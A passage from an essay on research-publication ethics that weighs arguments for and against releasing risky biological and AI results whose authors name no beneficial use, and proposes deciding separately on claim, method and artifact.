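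The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, lists several of them: making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it escape the immune system, reviving an extinct one such as the 1918 virus, and building "mirror life", microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. The rules cover all pathogens, while earlier rules covered a limited set. A government board reviews other proposals that may be dangerous and advises the funding agency. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

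These are the only rules under which failing to name a benefit can clearly stop a project. Researchers and universities must assess risks and benefits before they apply, so a proposal for dangerous work that names no benefit should fail. The seven prohibited kinds of work are barred however great their benefit. The bird flu and 1918 experiments would probably both be ineligible today.

Scientists have criticised the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and they remain suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down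 such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

Refusing to fund an experiment avoids the problem that nobody can unpublish a result. But the funder has to decide before anyone knows the result, and the mousepox team was only trying to control mice. The new policy partly deals with this by requiring researchers to keep checking their work. It doesn't cover the horsepox experiment, which an American company paid for and a Canadian laboratory carried out. CIDRAP reports that a working group will look into controls on privately funded research.

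The government chose to monitor biology done with AI rather than prohibit it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a group of agencies that will follow developments, including research done entirely on computers. The software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules would presumably fall under this monitoring but not under the funding prohibition.

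### Governments and the release of models

Most governments can only ask researchers not to publish. Google voluntarily consulted American officials about its quantum result, and the official who objected to the milk paper could only write a letter. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about them is "born secret", meaning classified by default, even if a private citizen works it out.

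In March 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had worked out the mechanism without access to secret documents. The magazine argued that publication would help the public question nuclear policy, which secrecy kept in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of a unilateral decision, since four governments are thought to have known the mechanism and all kept it secret. That September, about six months after the order, a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published its article.

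No American law gives the government comparable power over AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans but does not let the state block a release. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order would work for a model on the company's own servers, but a recall does little once other people have the weights, as happened with VibeVoice. None of these laws makes a release depend on whether the developer has named a good use.

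The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, concerned access by foreign nationals, the usual subject of export controls. These controls exempt public information, an exemption the bird flu teams lost by agreeing to limit access. The exemption also works badly for AI because, as Wasil and colleagues point out, it can encourage companies to make information public to escape the controls. An order like the one Anthropic received could easily cover a developer that vets its users and keeps its weights, but may not cover one that gives its weights to everyone.

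## Should a result be published when its authors claim no benefit?

The rules of conferences, journals and governments rarely settle what should happen when researchers name no good use for a risky result. Philosophers usually treat risky research as a dilemma. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) describes how the same research can serve good and bad purposes, so that a scientist who promotes health may also give someone the means to kill innocent people. A result with no good use seems to lack one side of this dilemma, which favors withholding it. Four arguments for publishing apply even when no use is stated, and one argument against publishing relies on that absence.

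### The value of knowledge

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, who ran the Institute for Advanced Study, recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner says he replied that the real credit for radio belonged to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had never thought about use. Flexner wanted scientists to follow their curiosity, and did not justify this by its later usefulness.

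The sociologist Robert Merton adds a reason to publish. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, describes findings as the common property of scientists. The discoverer gets recognition and little else, and secrecy breaks the norm. Scientists had mixed feelings even about Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself, perhaps out of modesty. Together these ideas make an argument:

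1. Knowledge is valuable in itself, whether or not anyone uses it.
2. Nobody can foresee how people will use a result, so possible uses should not affect the decision.
3. Findings belong to everyone, so whoever makes one should share it.

Knowledge can be valuable in itself without outweighing everything else. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, points out that if knowledge did outweigh everything else, governments should pay for schools and health care only as far as they help science. The philosopher Kitcher, in *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), imagines research showing that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish explodes with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Even people who think science is morally neutral might agree that the researchers should stop. They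 could reply that such clear cases are extremely rare and that nobody can calculate the consequences of ordinary research, which holds only if uses are unforeseeable.

Unforeseen harms are as possible as unforeseen benefits, and Flexner's examples include both. Innocent chemistry led to nitroglycerine and poison gas, and innocent engineering to the bomber. Flexner thought scientists no more to blame for this than for an earthquake, and six years before Hiroshima he praised the physicists who had released the energy of the atom. One could reply that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, so the value of knowledge decides. That is reasonable for Maxwell's equations, but a capability demonstration has already shown what someone can do with the result. Douglas adds that scientists can't know what an experiment will find, but they face much less uncertainty when they decide whether to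 publish a result. Misuse is more likely if there is a clear route from the result to a weapon and some people want that weapon.

Merton was describing what scientists believe, which doesn't show that they are right. In a later footnote, he wrote that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. The norm of sharing has a good purpose, since researchers build on each other's findings, but they can often do so without everyone having every detail at once.

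The mousepox paper is a good test of the premise that nobody can foresee a result's uses. The team had not expected its result, although *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that another Australian group thought it predictable. The premise may have held when the experiment began, but it no longer held at publication, because the team knew what the virus did when it submitted the paper.

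### The warning argument

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. Socher later defended releasing Salesforce's own language model by saying that these models were dangerous, and that researchers therefore needed access to them. Shevlane and Dafoe report both statements. People can change their minds about a danger, but if the right decision is to publish in either case, the danger has no influence on it. A danger is a reason to publish only if five things are true:

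1. Defenders do not know about the danger.
2. Publication will tell them.
3. A defence exists.
4. Defenders will put it in place before attackers use the result.
5. A private warning would not be enough.

Defenders often already know about a danger before a demonstration is published. The websites that Firesheep targeted did, but several acted only after the tool came out. The argument for publishing can therefore also apply when defenders know about a danger and do nothing.

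Publishing a capability demonstration also informs attackers, who may be more interested in it than defenders are. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Japan inferred from the Geneva protocols, which condemned biological weapons, that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme. Both warnings drew attention to a weapon without giving potential victims much to do about it. Advice to replace 1,024-bit RSA keys is a better warning because it consists mostly of the fix.

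Some weaknesses can't be fixed, but people can sometimes work around them, for example by agreeing on a secret phrase with relatives. Such defences tend to spread slowly, so attackers may act first.

The risk of publishing a dangerous capability to warn defenders depends on what attackers could do before defenders have prepared. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* compares the new botulinum toxin with the mousepox result. The worst plausible use of the toxin was a new terrorist weapon that would be difficult to spread widely, while a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. Raising the alarm about the mousepox result therefore needs a stronger justification. Authors can reduce the risk by publishing the claim first and the method after defenders have prepared, provided that attackers can't easily work out the method from the claim.

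A private warning was enough to get the DNA-screening software repaired, but private warnings work less well when researchers can't identify the defenders or when defenders ignore them.

In the case of the 40,000 toxic molecules, the premise that defenders did not know was true of the authors' own company and probably of similar ones. The premise that they would put a defence in place seems to have been false.

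### The inevitability argument

Flexner called Marconi "inevitable" because Maxwell and Hertz had already done the essential work. Authors of risky papers sometimes make the same argument about themselves:

1. Someone else will soon find and publish the same result.
2. A short delay is worth nothing.
3. Authors are responsible only for the difference their own paper makes.

Other people may hold back too. Douglas notes that any of the bird flu researchers could have broken their 2012 pause, but it lasted a year. Someone could reply that few laboratories could do those experiments, while a single hobbyist can build a voice cloner. The premise that someone else would do the work anyway is therefore stronger in some fields than others, and it is usually stronger for the last technical step than for the original idea.

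Months or years may be long enough to prepare a defence or write a regulation. Douglas adds that a small delay in one area can hold up all the work that depends on it, so many small delays can add up. But a delay only helps if somebody uses it. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws while attackers had no model like Mythos Preview, whereas some banks kept accepting voiceprints for years after they had reason to stop.

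Douglas also questions whether authors are responsible only for the difference they make, and compares research with climate change. One person's emissions may have no significant effect, but many people think individuals still have a reason not to join a group that collectively does harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field leads to a similar conclusion, and the objection that one author's silence may protect nobody applies to both.

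The argument that a result will come out anyway shows only that publishing it does little harm, even if all the argument's premises are true. If another team is about to publish the same thing, this team's paper also does little good, apart from the credit its authors receive, so they still need a reason to publish.

The premises about rivals and delay were both true of Google's quantum circuits, but two months of secrecy might have been valuable if machines that could run the circuits had existed.

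### The accountability argument

Researchers who disagree about openness in AI often disagree about the risks of secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace many of these disputes to different beliefs about risk, about whether restrictions work, and about how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. They warn that restricting research could leave a few wealthy groups and countries in control of AI, and that laboratories could use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was either futile or a way to create hype. The argument is as follows:

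1. Outsiders cannot check a result if its authors hide the method.
2. Without such checks, authors can exaggerate a result, or protect a commercial lead and call it caution.
3. Only publication to everyone makes proper checking possible.

Outsiders can sometimes check part of a hidden result, as with Google's proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic, but only the part the authors agree to show them.

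Scientists also lose credit by keeping results secret, and companies may lose sales. But a company can gain more from a secret than from a paper, and academics may also want to keep results from their rivals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* quotes Keim's commentary on the botulinum case, which calls it unethical to impede competing researchers for "personal, professional, or commercial motives".

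A few independent experts may be able to check a result as well as the whole world could, but authors may choose friendly experts. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see what projects laboratories are running, which helps to hold laboratories to account. An expert who checks one result for its authors doesn't give outsiders that view.

The botulinum toxin case supports the premise that hidden results are hard to check, since the toxin's discoverers wrongly believed that no existing antitoxin worked. But it contradicts the premise that only full publication allows checking, because the evidence that an existing antitoxin did work came from laboratories that had received the bacterium.

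### The burden of proof

The argument against publishing starts from the missing benefit:

1. Publishing a risky result is justified only if its benefits outweigh its risks.
2. The authors are in the best position to know the benefits.
3. They claim none.
4. The result carries a real risk.

If these premises are true, even a small risk outweighs a benefit of zero, and the authors should withhold the result.

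Scholars disagree about who bears the burden of proof when research might cause harm. Kitcher considers research into whether people of some races or either sex are naturally less suited to certain roles. In his example, the evidence is usually unclear, the public takes weak evidence for inequality as strong, and the resulting harm falls on people who are already worse off. He concludes that scientists should not do such research, but that in general they should give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt and give up a line of research only when the consequences would clearly be bad. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* instead recommends that scientists usually be cautious when they are unsure how dangerous information is, because underestimating a hazard is worse than overestimating it.

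These defaults suit different risks. Publishing a text generator too readily leads to harm that people can probably limit, and too much caution delays some research. Publishing smallpox research too readily could kill millions of people. The worse the plausible outcome, the more reasonable it is to ask authors to identify a benefit before they publish.

Kitcher's critics mostly address a different kind of harm. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* finds some of his key premises unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that open criticism lets a community of scientists overcome its biases. That is a serious reply when the harm comes from people believing something false, but it is much weaker for a working exploit, because criticizing the exploit doesn't stop it from working.

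Authors don't always know what their work will be useful for. Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. Some results also benefit people only by warning them. Google named no good use for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, but the announcement helped persuade Cloudflare to bring its deadline forward. A rule that counted only uses would have suppressed that announcement.

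The rule would also reward authors who copy out a standard list of uses. As an illustration, suppose that 60 of 100 risky results have a real use, that authors with a real use name it 95% of the time, and that authors without one claim a use anyway 80% of the time.

| | Real use | No real use | Share with a real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors name a use | 57 | 32 | 64% |
| Authors name none | 3 | 8 | 27% |

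A stated use raises the chance of a real use only from 60% to 64%, while a missing one lowers it to 27%, so reviewers learn more when no use is stated. But if they start to reject every paper without a stated use, they will punish teams for being candid. The last eleven teams will then add a use, and reviewers will no longer be able to tell from the statements which results are useful.

The last premise also needs a threshold for "real", because almost any result could help somebody do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that information is high-risk only if it lets someone do significantly more than they could with widely available knowledge. By this standard, a paper that repeats a well-known method would usually not be high-risk, whatever its authors say about benefits.

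A strict rule against publishing results with no claimed benefit would hold back VoxMel TTS, whose ethics statement lists no uses, but allow M5-TTS, whose statement lists several. Both papers present voice-cloning speech synthesisers with much the same uses, so in this case the lack of a claimed benefit was a poor guide to the actual benefits.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that when authors name no benefit, somebody should ask what publication would be good for. The answer can come from a reviewer or a defender as well as from the authors. Kitcher rejects what he calls the "myth of purity", the idea that scientists escape moral criticism if they have no practical aims. Researchers have to be able to justify ignoring the practical consequences of their work, and they can't when other people will obviously apply it harmfully. So it isn't enough for Microsoft to call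 VALL-E 2 a research project.

### What a missing benefit means for each layer

Most of these arguments apply to some parts of a release better than others. The burden-of-proof argument is strongest for the artifact.

The lack of a beneficial use hardly matters when deciding whether to publish the claim that a capability exists, because that claim would have few direct uses even if the technology had many. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can act on the warning, and whether it would prompt attackers to look for the capability.

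The lack of a claimed use matters more for the method than for the result. Other researchers may think of uses that the authors missed, and some will want to check the work. These are good enough reasons to publish a method with ordinary risks. If the method could cause a disaster, they justify sharing it only with people who will check it or build defences, for example under the arrangement that IBBIS runs for the redesigned proteins.

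Most good uses of a result require the artifact itself. If nobody, including the authors, can name such a use, a public release mainly helps attackers and curious people. Defenders sometimes need the artifact to test their own systems or train a detector, but they are often few enough to receive it privately. The artifact also helps the least skilled attackers most, and its authors usually can't take it back once it is public.

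Publishing a method can eventually have the same effect as releasing the artifact, because others can use the method to copy it, as happened with several withheld voice cloners. When others can do this quickly, authors who would not release the artifact need a reason to publish the method.

### Three norms compared

A field could adopt one of three simple norms. Authors could publish unless someone shows that harm is likely, withhold unless someone shows a benefit, or decide separately for each layer according to whether a defence exists. The table shows roughly what each norm would have meant for four of the cases.

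| Case | Publish unless harm is shown | Withhold unless a benefit is shown | Decide by layer and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice | Everything | Everything, because people can make podcasts with it | Claim and method, and weights without the part that copies voices |
| Google's quantum circuits | Everything | Nothing, unless a warning counts as a benefit | Claim at once, and circuits too while no machine can run them |
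| Firesheep | Nothing | Nothing, unless a warning counts | Claim at once, tool after a deadline for repairs |
| Toxic molecules | Probably everything, since nobody had made them | Nothing, unless a warning counts | Claim and outline, but not the list |

The easiest norm to follow is to publish unless someone shows harm, and it protects research done out of curiosity. It works well if authors can correct their mistakes, as they can when a model runs only on their own servers. But evidence of harm usually comes after the release. By the time Microsoft learned how people were misusing VibeVoice, those people already had the files.

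Withholding a result unless its authors show a benefit makes sense for experiments that could start a pandemic, where the American government already asks for a benefit before it provides funding. This works less well as a general norm, whether or not warnings count as a benefit. If they don't, people who have found a danger can't publish it unless they can claim some other benefit. If they do, nearly any harmful result qualifies, because its authors can always say that they meant to alert the public.

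Deciding separately whether to publish the claim, the method and the artifact, based on what defences are available, avoids this problem because it sets a higher standard for warnings. Authors can publish the claim when the people at risk can act on it. If a few of those people control the repair, authors can tell them privately first. The method can follow once defences are in place, or earlier if it would add little to what attackers can already do. Authors should release the artifact publicly only if someone can name a use that requires it. The lack of a stated benefit counts heavily only in the decision about the artifact.

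This norm is the best of the three but the hardest to apply. Authors may be wrong about whether a defence exists, as the botulinum researchers were, and they often know little about the people who would have to build one. Douglas suggests an agency that advises scientists on how people are likely to use their findings. Scientists could then leave most of the assessment to such institutions, as a defence lawyer leaves it to the court to reach a just verdict. But this works only if the institutions do their part, and Douglas finds that most do not. Even if they did, Douglas thinks scientists should make at least a quick assessment of their own when there is a clear risk of serious misuse.

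Mistakes also do less harm under this norm, because a team that wrongly publishes a claim gives away less than one that wrongly publishes a working system.

Kitcher's distinction between what scientists ought not to do and what governments should forbid applies to all three norms. Kitcher opposes banning research into racial differences because people would assume that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth. A ban on publishing a dangerous capability can backfire similarly. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that a public row over whether to release a result shows attackers which approaches experts fear, and may reward researchers who want notoriety. Authors can avoid such a row by deciding what to release before they submit the paper or announce the result.
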